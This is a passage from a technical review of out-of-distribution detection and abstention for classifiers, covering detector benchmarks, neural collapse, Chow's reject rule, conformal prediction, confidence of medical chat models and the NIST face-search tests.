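Zhang and colleagues designed OpenOOD v1.5 to compare detectors under the same conditions. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, the suite uses a ResNet-18 and three training runs. For the full ImageNet, it uses pretrained versions of ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT and Swin. No detector has performed best on all of its benchmarks. The suite can tune a detector's settings on a sample of unfamiliar pictures, which favours detectors with more settings to tune. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tuned theirs on familiar pictures only, so the two comparisons don't measure quite the same thing.

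Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 ResNet-50 models that differed only in how their makers had trained them on ImageNet. They tested 21 detectors with these models on eight unfamiliar datasets, ranging from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and artificial images that imitate faulty sensors.

Averaged over all detectors and sets, AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the original training recipe, and then fell slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. A correlation of −0.08 is close to none, so someone who switches to a more accurate ResNet-50 shouldn't expect better detection, though the result doesn't mean that accurate classifiers are bad at detection. Most of the networks below 76.2% had been trained to resist deliberately altered images, which lowers accuracy,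 so the rise may not apply to ordinary networks.

As accuracy rose, performance fell sharply for SCALE and ReAct, which alter the feature values before computing the energy, but barely changed for GEN. Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to training recipes such as MixUp and CutMix, which train the network on blends of two pictures. These recipes compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logit, so familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlap more in their values. Scores that use the geometry of the features were comparatively stable.

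Results on medical images are similarly mixed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that feature-based scores lead on OpenMIBOOD, a benchmark for unfamiliar medical images, but that another medical study found no score that beat confidence across every source of failure. Both findings can be right, because confidence is best at detecting ordinary errors, and a benchmark may count those as failures too.

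### Convolutional networks and transformers

*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compared 17 scores on three convolutional networks and two transformers. This table gives the average AUROC over eight unfamiliar datasets for the three networks trained on ImageNet. The last three scores use the whole training set as their reference.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 |
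| Largest logit | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.852 |
| k-NN distance | 0.795 | 0.778 | 0.859 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 0.839 | 0.848 | 0.902 |
| CORE | 0.875 | 0.851 | 0.910 |

On these networks, the normalised Mahalanobis score beat confidence by about 0.05 every time, while k-NN distance did about as well as confidence. Whether a distance score beats class probabilities therefore depends on which distance the detector uses.

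In their main results, Yang and colleagues report a much larger gap between convolutional networks and transformers. The AUROC of k-NN fell from 0.815 for a ResNet-18 to 0.448 for ViT, which is worse than guessing. But k-NN could use all the training pictures for the ResNet-18, which was trained on CIFAR-100, and only 1% of the ImageNet training pictures for ViT. With all of the ImageNet pictures, k-NN's AUROC on ViT was 0.778, just below the 0.795 for ResNet-50. On Swin, k-NN did worse with 10% of the pictures (0.714) than with either 1% (0.836) or all of them (0.859). An unsuitable k could cause this pattern. Sun and colleagues had reduced k from 1,000 to 10 when they kept only 1% of the pictures.

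Some other scores did fail on transformers. ASH, which sets small feature values to zero before computing the energy, had an AUROC of 0.837 on ResNet-50, 0.368 on ViT and 0.534 on Swin. It relies on most features being near zero, as they tend to be after a ReLU, but the features of these transformers are spread more evenly. Feature-based scores do not always get worse on transformers, however. The original Mahalanobis score rose from 0.636 on ResNet-50 to 0.772 on ViT and 0.879 on Swin.

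CORE combines both kinds of evidence. It splits a picture's feature vector into a part along the chosen class's weight vector and a remainder. For each class, it stores the average direction of the remainder in a sample of training pictures. A new picture gets a high familiarity score if its remainder points in a similar direction and its energy is typical of familiar pictures. Averaged over all five networks, the AUROC was 0.806 for energy alone, 0.813 for the remainder alone, and 0.849 for the combination.

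The classifier can use the remainder to score other classes, so Yang and colleagues are not quite right to describe it as information that the classifier discards. In the toy network, the feature vector (1.5, 0.5) splits into (1.5, 0) and a remainder of (0, 0.5) for class A, and class B's logit of 1 comes entirely from that remainder. The two signals had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40 in the tests, so they are only partly independent. Still, combining them helped on every network, which suggests that logits and feature directions each contain useful information that the other lacks.

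CORE wasn't the best method in every test either. On the two networks trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROCs were 0.821 and 0.808, while ComboOOD, which adds Mahalanobis and k-NN distances, had 0.877 and 0.851.

### Contaminated test sets

A ranking of methods is unreliable if the test pictures are flawed. In 2023, Julian Bitterwolf, Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein inspected the sets of supposedly unfamiliar pictures then used to test ImageNet classifiers and found pictures of ImageNet's own classes in them. They built NINCO as a replacement and checked its pictures one by one. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) note in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that this contamination had distorted results on the popular sets.

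Contamination can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a test set of 100 supposedly unfamiliar pictures contains 20 of familiar objects, photographed in an unusual style. Detector A accepts 10% of the 80 truly unfamiliar pictures and 95% of the 20 familiar ones, which makes 8 + 19 = 27. Detector B accepts 15% of the truly unfamiliar pictures but only half of the familiar ones, because it reacts to the style, which makes 12 + 10 = 22. The published FPR95 would be 27% for A and 22% for B, so B would rank higher, although A is better at both rejecting unfamiliar pictures and accepting familiar ones.

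The test's set of familiar pictures has errors too. Other researchers had relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined these and found that 962 did show one of ImageNet's thousand classes, 980 were too ambiguous to settle, and 655 showed something else. One of the 655 showed a Denison barb, a small fish, but was labelled as an electric ray. If a detector correctly flagged this picture as unfamiliar, an ordinary test would count it as a false alarm.

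The 655 pictures became a new test set, which is very hard partly because people had already mistaken these objects for ImageNet classes. The pictures also come from the same collection as the familiar ones, so a detector can't rely on differences in style. Even with the best of 21 scores for each of eight classifiers, the detector still accepted between 64.4% and 80.2% of the unfamiliar pictures as familiar.

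A Mahalanobis-type score was best for six of the eight classifiers. For ResNet-50, it led the next score by 2.1 percentage points, or about 14 pictures, which is too few to show a reliable advantage. The result still shows that distance scores can compete on near-OOD pictures when the network and dataset are large, which the VGG-13 results on small pictures gave little reason to expect.

### Why no score has won everywhere

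Even with clean test sets and a fixed network, the ranking of two scores can change when the unfamiliar pictures change. Suppose that in the toy network, familiar pictures of class A often lie about 1.5 units from A's mean. An unfamiliar picture with the feature vector (1, 1) lies at an ordinary distance of 1.4 units, but its confidence is only 50%. Another with the feature vector (20, 10) has a confidence of almost 100% but lies 20.6 units away. Checking confidence would flag the first picture as unfamiliar but miss the second, and checking distance would do the opposite. Which score performs better depends on how many pictures of each kind the test set contains, and this can't be determined from the training data.

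Changing the network moves the same pictures to different places in feature space and can remove the property a score relies on, such as ASH's near-zero features or the equal vector lengths that the original Mahalanobis score needs. A combined score such as CORE is less affected when one part fails, but someone still has to decide how much weight each part gets. Fang and colleagues' theorems already gave reason to doubt that one detector could work for every source.

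### Choosing a score from the trained features

If the best score depends on the network's features, measuring those features might show which score to use. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried this with eight measurements related to neural collapse, including how tightly each class's training features cluster, how evenly the class means are spread, and how closely the weight vectors line up with the means. Networks with similar measurements tended to have similar rankings of scores, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 depending on the type of training.

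For each of the 22 scores, they trained a small model to predict from the eight measurements whether the score would be in the top group. They trained these models using only VGG-13 networks, then applied them to ResNet-18 networks. They shortlisted every score with a predicted chance of at least 50%. Shortlisting scores for a new network requires no unfamiliar pictures and no knowledge of how unfamiliar they will be.

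They judged each shortlist by its regret, which is the AUGRC of the best score on the shortlist minus that of the best score overall. If three scores have AUGRCs of 10, 12 and 15 and the shortlist contains only the last two, the regret is 12 − 10 = 2. A regret of zero means the shortlist contains the best score. The table gives the average regret on the ResNet-18 networks. CTM was the best choice for someone who always used the same score.

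| Unfamiliar pictures | Always CTM | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

Compared with always using CTM, the predicted shortlist cut regret by 55% for near, 75% for mid and 80% for far pictures. These figures overstate the benefit of the prediction, because regret counts only the best of the roughly eight scores on the shortlist. A random shortlist of the same size achieved more than half of each reduction. Compared with the random shortlist, the predicted shortlist cut regret by 36%, 36% and 65%. The prediction therefore still helps, but a user would have to choose among about eight scores without unfamiliar pictures to test them on.

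The method also didn't carry over well to other kinds of network. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, a random shortlist did about as well as the predicted one. For ImageNet, simply using the normalised Mahalanobis score may be more useful. It was the best choice in 34% of tests, more often than any other score, compared with 6% for the original Mahalanobis score.

### Whether neural collapse helps detection

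The measurements predict which scores do well, but they don't show whether more collapse makes detection better or worse. It could help, because tight clusters leave more empty space between classes, where an unfamiliar picture would stand out, but it could also hurt by discarding information that would have distinguished the picture from a familiar one.

*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) makes a case for distance scores. In a collapsed network, a familiar picture should be close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others. If its squared distances to four means are 1, 9, 9 and 9, their variance is 12. An unfamiliar picture with squared distances of 8, 9, 9 and 9 has a variance of only 0.19. Kim and Yoon's score adds this variance to the usual distance to the nearest mean. The argument fails for an unfamiliar picture that falls inside a familiar cluster, because its distances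 follow the same pattern as a familiar picture's. Exactly equal distances between the means of ImageNet's thousand classes also require at least 999 features, and the ViT they used has 768.

By contrast, *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse squeezes the features into so few directions that detectors miss simple differences in structure. Researchers also disagree about what an earlier study by Haas and colleagues shows. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites it as showing that nearly collapsed features make detection harder, while Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, cite it as showing that collapse helps.

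Harun and colleagues tested this by adding two layers before a network's linear head, with frozen weights arranged to encourage collapse. They trained the network on 100 ImageNet classes and discouraged collapse in the earlier layers by penalising features that lay too close together. Using the energy score computed from the added layers, a VGG17 network accepted 65.1% of unfamiliar pictures as familiar, averaged over eight sets. Using the score computed from the earlier layers, it accepted 87.6%.

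The pattern reversed for generalisation, which here means how accurately a new classifier, trained on the features, can label the pictures in the eight unfamiliar sets. Its error rate was 41.9% with features from the earlier layers and 66.4% with features from the added layers. This fits Hui and colleagues' finding that collapsed features were less useful for a second task.

The benefit for detection is less certain than it looks from these numbers. An ordinary VGG17 accepted 94.9% of the unfamiliar pictures and an ordinary ResNet-18 accepted 97.4%. Guessing would accept 95%, so both baselines were very weak. Some of the results also don't fit the claim, because bunching alone can't explain them. In a small vision transformer, the full method reduced the share accepted from 90.2% to 83.2% even though the features became slightly less bunched. VGG17's features were slightly more bunched with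 one added layer than with two, but it accepted 87.4% of unfamiliar pictures with one layer and 65.1% with two.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reached the opposite conclusion with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Ray used CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its class. With the penalty, the average AUROC was 0.937, and without it 0.948. The designs differ in almost every respect:

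| | Harun and colleagues | Ray |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 100 ImageNet classes | CIFAR-10 |
| Source of extra collapse | frozen weights in added layers | penalty for distance from the class centre |
| Score | energy | Mahalanobis distance, similarity to class means and entropy, combined by a small network |
| Unfamiliar pictures used to train the detector | none | house numbers and noise |
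| Effect of extra collapse | FPR95 fell from 74.0% to 65.1% | AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.937 |

The last row for Harun and colleagues compares frozen added layers with trainable ones in VGG17, which isolates the effect better than comparing different layers of one network. Their evidence is stronger than Ray's because the difference is larger and they tested several architectures. Ray trained the version without CenterLoss only once. The five runs with CenterLoss had AUROCs from 0.921 to 0.945, a spread larger than the difference Ray attributes to CenterLoss. The single run without it beat all five, so the effect may be real, but the comparison needs repeating.

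The two results could also both be correct, because they concern different scores. The Mahalanobis score divides squared differences in each direction by the variance of the training features in that direction. If CenterLoss reduces the standard deviation in some direction to 0.001, the score multiplies squared differences in that direction by a million, and tiny irrelevant variations can dominate it. Ray suggests a problem of this kind. The energy score doesn't involve that division, so the reduced variance needn't harm it.

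To settle the question, researchers would have to train networks that differ only in their degree of collapse, several times at each level, and test both kinds of score on the same checked pictures. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also suggest training with controlled degrees of collapse in future work. The networks would need similar accuracy on familiar pictures, and researchers would have to measure collapse on both training and new pictures. If energy and Mahalanobis distance both improved steadily as collapse increased, Harun and colleagues' claim would hold for both kinds of score. If energy improved while Mahalanobis distance got worse, the right amount of collapse would depend on which score the detector used.

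## Whether to output a label, a probability or no answer

A program can report a classifier's output as a label or as a probability for each class, or it can give no answer. The best choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. When the input is familiar, a short calculation using the classifier's probabilities identifies the best choice. On unfamiliar inputs, the calculation can fail badly because those probabilities may be wrong.

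### Labels, probabilities and costs

Often the next step in a process can use only a label. A sorting machine has to push a part into one bin or another, and a car has to either brake or not. Labels are also easy to audit, since an inspector can count how many were right. But every yes-or-no label depends on a threshold, and any threshold implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody wrote it down. A face-search program that returns only "match" doesn't show how close the score was to the threshold.

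Suppose a classifier screens scans for a disease, and the hospital rates a missed case as 100 units of harm and a false alarm as 5. The classifier gives one patient a 10% probability of being ill. Calling this patient healthy has an expected harm of 0.10 × 100 = 10, and calling the patient ill has an expected harm of 0.90 × 5 = 4.5. "Ill" is therefore the better label, even though the patient is probably healthy. A program with a threshold of 50% returns "healthy", and a doctor who sees only that label can't correct it.

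The right threshold is the probability p at which both labels have the same expected cost:

100p = 5(1 − p), so p = 5/105, or about 4.8%

With the threshold at 4.8%, this hospital loses nothing by using hard labels. Soft predictions are useful because costs differ between users. If a false alarm at another hospital leads to an operation and costs 50, the threshold there is 50/150, or 33%, and the patient at 10% should be labelled healthy. Both hospitals can use the same probability, but neither could recover that probability from the other's label.

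The method extends to any number of classes. For each label it could give, the program multiplies the probability of each possible true class by the loss from giving that label when that class is correct, then adds up the results. It picks the label with the lowest total. If all mistakes have the same loss, this is the most probable class.

### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one, and 0.1 for abstaining, because a person then has to look at the case. A label given with confidence c has an expected penalty of 1 − c, so the classifier should answer only when c is at least 90%, which keeps the expected penalty at or below 0.1. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule that a classifier should abstain whenever the expected penalty of the best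 label exceeds the penalty for abstaining.

In the screening example, suppose a radiologist's review costs 2 and always gives the right answer. For the patient at 10%, the expected cost is 10 for "healthy", 4.5 for "ill" and 2 for a review, so the program should refer the case. "Healthy" has the lowest expected cost below 2% and "ill" has the lowest above 60%, so the program should refer patients in between. If a review cost more than about 4.8, it would never be worthwhile, because one of the two labels would always have a lower expected cost.

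Refusing more cases usually leaves fewer errors among the rest. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) treats this trade-off as central to the field. Suppose one classifier refuses 500 of 1,000 cases and gets 1% of the others wrong, while a second refuses 100 and gets 3% of the others wrong. With Chow's penalties of 1 for an error and 0.1 for a refusal, the first classifier's total penalty is 50 + 5 = 55 and the second's is 10 + 27 = 37, so the second is better. If the penalty for an error is 10 instead of 1, the totals are 100 and 280, and the first is much better.

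Hospitals may be unable to measure the harm of a missed tumour and the value of ten minutes of a radiologist's time in the same unit. They can instead set a maximum error rate and have the classifier answer as many cases as possible within it, or set the share of cases it should answer and minimise the errors among them.

### Why the calculations fail on unfamiliar inputs

Both calculations need probabilities that match actual frequencies. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and 10% of the patients to whom the classifier gives a 1% probability of illness are ill. The program labels all these patients healthy, with a calculated expected loss of 1 per patient, but the true expected loss is 10. The threshold of 4.8% is still correct, but the probabilities are wrong, and temperature scaling on the old scanner's images may not correct them.

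Chow's rule fails more completely when none of the available classes is correct. If a cat-and-dog classifier labels an aeroplane "cat" with 95% confidence, the rule accepts the label because the estimated probability of error is only 5%. The actual probability is 100%, because both labels are wrong.

### Adding a score for unfamiliarity

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out what the best rule would be if the designer knew both the familiar and the unfamiliar source. Let π be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, and let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be how likely each source is to produce the input x. The expected error on x, if it is familiar, is r(x). There are three further costs: ε₁ for refusing a familiar input, ε₂ for labelling an unfamiliar one, and ε₃ for refusing an unfamiliar one. The two choices then cost, up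 to a common factor:

- answering: (1 − π) p_in(x) r(x) + π p_out(x) ε₂
- refusing: (1 − π) p_in(x) ε₁ + π p_out(x) ε₃

Answering is cheaper when the first is smaller. Dividing both by (1 − π) p_in(x) and rearranging gives

r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) × π/(1 − π) × g(x) < ε₁

where g(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x). The rule adds the expected error on a familiar input to a measure of how much better the unfamiliar source explains the input. If there are no unfamiliar inputs, π is zero, the second term vanishes and Chow's rule is left.

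For example, suppose the penalty is 0.1 for refusing any input and 1 for labelling an unfamiliar one, and 1% of inputs are unfamiliar. The factor in front of g(x) is then 0.9 × 1/99, or about 0.009. At 95% confidence and a g of 2, the total is 0.05 + 0.018 = 0.068, which is below 0.1, so the program answers. At the same confidence and a g of 8, the total is 0.123, so it refuses. Once g exceeds 11, the program refuses even at 100% confidence.

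Franc and colleagues also derived versions for designers who can't state the costs. In one, the designer sets a minimum share of familiar inputs to accept and a maximum share of unfamiliar ones, and the method minimises errors on the accepted familiar inputs within those limits. The best score is again r(x) plus some multiple of g(x). They tested this version on artificial data with three classes, where they knew both sources exactly, and required each detector to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones.

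| Score | AUROC | Errors among accepted familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| g(x) only | 0.88 | 15.7% |
| r(x) only | 0.76 | could not meet the target |
| Both, with the best weight | 0.88 | 13.3% |

Even the best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs, g(x), therefore let through more mistakes than the combined score, although its AUROC was just as high. AUROC doesn't measure whether the labels on accepted inputs are right.

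Nobody knows p_out for real pictures, as the goldfish example showed, so g(x) has to come from an OOD score such as k-NN distance. Franc and colleagues combined k-NN distance with confidence for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar pictures. The error rate on accepted familiar pictures was 0.65% for the combination, 0.67% for k-NN alone and 0.68% for confidence alone. The combination made only about two fewer errors than confidence alone per 8,000 accepted pictures. They had also set the limit on unfamiliar pictures loosely enough for every method to meet it, and they chose the weight for combining the two scores on the same pictures they used to evaluate the methods, so the combination was almost certain to do at least as well as either score alone.

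They report that their combinations beat the other methods on every measure, but their results include exceptions. For a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing, ReAct had an AUROC of 0.985, while the better combination had 0.976. The derivation is a good reason to use two scores, though the size of the benefit on real data is much less certain.

### Refusing likely errors or unfamiliar inputs

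Some unfamiliar inputs, such as a cartoon of a goldfish, have a correct label, although Franc and colleagues assume that none do. If the classifier gets the label right, refusing to answer only wastes someone's time. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that most research on unfamiliar inputs has the wrong target for this reason. Researchers usually begin their papers by promising to catch a classifier's mistakes, but then test whether a score separates familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. This test penalises a detector for accepting a correctly labelled cartoon and rewards it for accepting a familiar picture that the classifier got wrong.

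One proposal is to judge every score by the error rate among accepted pictures, averaged as the threshold loosens. Suppose a score ranks four pictures from most to least trustworthy, and the classifier mislabelled the third. The error rate is 0% with one picture accepted, 0% with two, 33% with three and 25% with all four, an average of 14.6%. If the mislabelled picture came last, the average would be 6.3%.

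A method also scores better on Jaeger and colleagues' measure if it prevents errors. ConfidNet, an add-on trained to predict the probability of the true class, had earlier beaten Monte Carlo dropout at ranking errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Monte Carlo dropout averages many passes with random parts of the network switched off. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it scored better on this measure, with 6.7% on CIFAR-100 against ConfidNet's 7.3% (lower is better).

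Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers familiar pictures, damaged pictures, new subtypes of known classes, and new classes. Plain softmax confidence or its dropout version was best or close to best on everything except the new classes. These are some of the results for a vision transformer, on the same measure (lower is better):

| Test pictures | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, familiar | 0.2% | 0.5% |
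| BREEDS, new subtypes of known classes | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-100, damaged | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Wildlife cameras, new species | 26.7% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| House numbers, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 5.3% | 4.9% |

For the last three rows, the researchers removed familiar pictures that the classifier had mislabelled, so that the test measured only how well each score detected new classes. The Mahalanobis score did best on two of the three, by small margins. The researchers used the original version of the score. Normalising the feature vectors, a later fix, might have reduced the gap where it did worse.

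Rounding can make confidence less useful for detecting errors. Computers commonly store numbers with 32 bits, which rounds a confidence of 99.999999% to exactly 100%, so a very confident network gives many pictures the same score. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit ones. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using the higher precision, or temperature scaling before softmax, and point out that rounding may have weakened the confidence baseline in other studies of transformers.

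Li and colleagues would object that some users want to know whether the source has changed. If a camera lens is slowly getting dirty, for example, an alarm is useful even while most labels are still right. Jaeger and colleagues accept the outlier label for tasks with no classifier, where there are no mistakes to catch. But for someone deciding case by case whether to act on a label, their target of catching mistakes seems better, since a right label does no harm wherever the picture came from. Under the combined rule, the cartoon goldfish then counts as familiar, and only pictures with no correct label count as unfamiliar.

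### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, offers something between a label and a refusal. The program returns a set of labels, and the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 80%. The usual procedure needs n labelled examples held out from training:

1. For each held-out example, compute 1 minus the probability the classifier gave the correct class.
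2. Sort these n scores. For 80% coverage, take the score at position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new input, return every class whose probability is at least 1 − q.

Suppose nine held-out examples have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85, where each score is one minus the probability given to the correct class. For 80% coverage, the threshold q is the score at position 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, which is 0.60, so the set includes every class with a probability of at least 40%. A picture given 90% for goldfish and 7% for tench gets the set {goldfish}. One given 55% for goldfish and 42% for tench gets {goldfish, tench}. If the three highest probabilities are 38%, 35% and 27%, the set is empty, which a system can treat as a refusal to answer.

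The guarantee follows from counting. If the new example comes from the same source as the nine held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. The set contains the right label exactly when that score is in the first eight places, which happens 80% of the time. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated or make no sense, though a poor classifier produces larger sets.

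The 80% coverage is an average over possible held-out sets as well as new inputs. With nine held-out examples, a user's actual coverage typically varies by about 12 percentage points either way. With 1,000 examples and a target of 90%, it varies by about one point.

The guarantee is also an average over patients, so it can hold even when the sets are wrong for every ill patient. If 5% of patients are ill and every set contains only "healthy", coverage is 95%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee. Computing a separate q for each class prevents this if the hospital has enough held-out examples of ill patients.

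The counting argument needs exchangeability, which means that every order of the held-out examples and the new one is equally likely. This holds for independent draws from one source, but a shift in the data can break it. If blur makes the classifier give the right class less than 40% in half of all blurred pictures, coverage on blurred pictures is 50%, and the sets may look no different. Coverage is zero for pictures from a new class, because no set can contain a label that isn't on the list. The aeroplane that the classifier rated 95% "cat" would get the set {cat}, and a single label is the most precise answer the method can give.

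Weighting the held-out examples can restore the guarantee under covariate shift. Each example counts in proportion to how much more common inputs like it are in the new source than in the old one. This requires knowing those ratios, and it can't help with inputs that the old source never produced.

The same counting can set the threshold for an OOD score. With 99 held-out familiar inputs, a threshold at the 95th smallest score wrongly flags 5% of new familiar inputs on average. This controls the false alarm rate but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the detector catches.

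### Chat models that can say "I don't know"

Chat models that read medical images can write that they decline to answer. They can also state a confidence, such as "90%", but they don't compute it as an image classifier does, by applying softmax to the logits of the possible diagnoses. A chat model generates the number as text, one piece at a time. It uses softmax to give each possible next piece of text a probability, and the confidence it states need not match any of these probabilities.

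The radiology benchmark RadLE tests whether such models leave a diagnosis to a person when they should. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) introduced the first version, which measured accuracy on 50 deliberately difficult cases. The lab's follow-up, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51%, or 57% averaged over three runs in another mode, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for expert radiologists.

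RadLE 2.0 (2026) has 200 cases and lets the model answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each model rates its confidence in its diagnosis from 0 to 4. A high-confidence diagnosis earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy but not the highest score.

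The maximum works out to ten points per case. A reader who answered every case with full confidence would need to be right about 69% of the time to score 758, and about 75% to match the radiologists. The scoring is fairly lenient towards guessing. If a confident answer gains or loses ten points, guessing raises the score on average whenever the model is right more than half the time. Under Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.1, the model would answer only when its probability of being right was at least 90%.

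Even so, the lab found that several models would have scored much better by declining more often. Open-weight models and those built for medicine answered nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The Decoder reports that the lab has announced a full scientific paper, which should make it easier to judge how much the ranking depends on the choice of cases and point values.

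A model that can decline to answer doesn't always do so when it should. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that could choose "none of the above" on mammograms, then replaced the image with a blank or an unrelated photo, or removed it. Two models then chose "none of the above" much more often on at least one of the two tasks. Another chose it for the unrelated photo but not for the blank or missing image, and MedGemma, a medical model, hardly ever chose it.

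Stated confidence is little better as a basis for refusing to answer. Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026), in *Confident but Unreliable*, found that models' average stated confidence on wrong answers about brain scans was between 82% and 97%. A confidence threshold could still work if right answers got slightly higher numbers than wrong ones. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, therefore tested directly whether confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. They asked eight models whether single slices of brain MRI showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, using 1,206 slices from patients treated for glioma, a brain tumour, and 2,682 from healthy volunteers.

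For the glioma patients, no threshold on stated confidence brought any model's error rate among accepted answers down to 5%, even when the researchers picked the threshold after seeing the results. At a 10% error rate, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could answer more than 2.5%. Temperature scaling can't help, because it leaves the order of the stated confidences unchanged. Some of the counted errors may be reasonable answers, since the correct labels came from outlines of the tumour and treated tissue, and the marked area may not be visible in every type of scan. But none of the four models retested on slices with large marked areas and clear negatives met the 5% target either.

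Gemma-4-12B's stated confidence depended mostly on whether it answered "yes" or "no". Its confidence averaged 96.9% when it correctly reported an abnormality and 97.0% when it wrongly reported one. For "no" answers, the average was 90.5%, whether they were right or wrong. Accepting every "yes" regardless of confidence covered 51.9% of the glioma slices at an error rate below 20%, more than the 48.3% that the best confidence threshold could cover.

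These results concern the confidence that models state when they have had no extra training for the task. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues cite other work in which decisions were often safer when they used the probabilities a model assigns to its answer text, or small classifiers trained on its internal features. Earlier studies of text models disagree about which signal is better calibrated.

A rule that works for one group of patients can fail for another. About 70% of the glioma slices showed an abnormality, and 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers were wrong. If only 10% of slices showed an abnormality and the model's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 81% of its "yes" answers would be wrong. The researchers recommend checking any threshold separately on each population it will be used for, with different patients from those used to choose it.

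## Whether test results carry over to systems in use

Unfamiliar inputs can be much rarer in daily use than in tests, so a detector that does well in a test may still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a system processes 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs and catches 70% of unfamiliar ones:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 99,900 familiar inputs | 4,995 | 94,905 |
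| 100 unfamiliar inputs | 70 | 30 |

Only 70 of the 5,065 alarms, or 1.4%, are for unfamiliar inputs. That is 14 times the rate from checking inputs at random, but a person who spent a minute on each alarm would need 84 hours to find all 70.

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. A typical ImageNet test might use the 50,000 validation pictures as familiar inputs and the 49,000 in SSB-hard as unfamiliar ones. With the same threshold, detection rates and AUROC, the detector would raise 2,500 false alarms and 34,300 true ones, so 93% of its alarms would be true.

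AUROC also gives almost no weight to the strict thresholds that a user would need. If the detector still caught 70 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs, it could raise at most 70 false alarms, or 0.07% of the familiar inputs, for at least half of its alarms to be real. The part of the curve below that false-alarm rate contributes at most 0.0007 to the AUROC. Two detectors could therefore both have an AUROC of 0.95 even if one caught 70% of unfamiliar inputs at that false-alarm rate and the other caught none.

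Setting such a strict threshold also takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 held-out familiar inputs, fewer than one on average would score above it, so the designer would have to guess where to put it.

### How face search works

Face search is a widely used system that classifies an input by comparing it with stored examples. A network turns a photograph of a face into a feature vector, which the industry calls a template. A program then scores how similar this vector is to each vector stored from photographs of known people. The operator can add a person by storing one more vector, without changing the network's weights.

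The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition programs for dozens of companies. Patrick Grother of NIST described the results in a talk in June. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) explains that the simplest use compares two photographs, such as one of a traveller's face and a passport picture. The program scores their similarity and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold chosen by the system's owner.

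Grother used four algorithms to compare two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. The algorithms' scores have no common unit. The false match rate in the table is the share of comparisons between different people that would score at least as high.

| Algorithm | Score | False match rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | below 1 in 2 million | strong match |
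| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | below 1 in 2 million | strong match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 1 in 500 | failed match |
| Cogent, 2014 | 2521 | about 1 in 2 | failed match |

NEC's score is higher than Paravision's but is much weaker evidence. The false match rate makes the scores comparable, although it isn't the probability that a match is wrong. That probability also depends on how many people the program compares and how likely the right person is to be among them.

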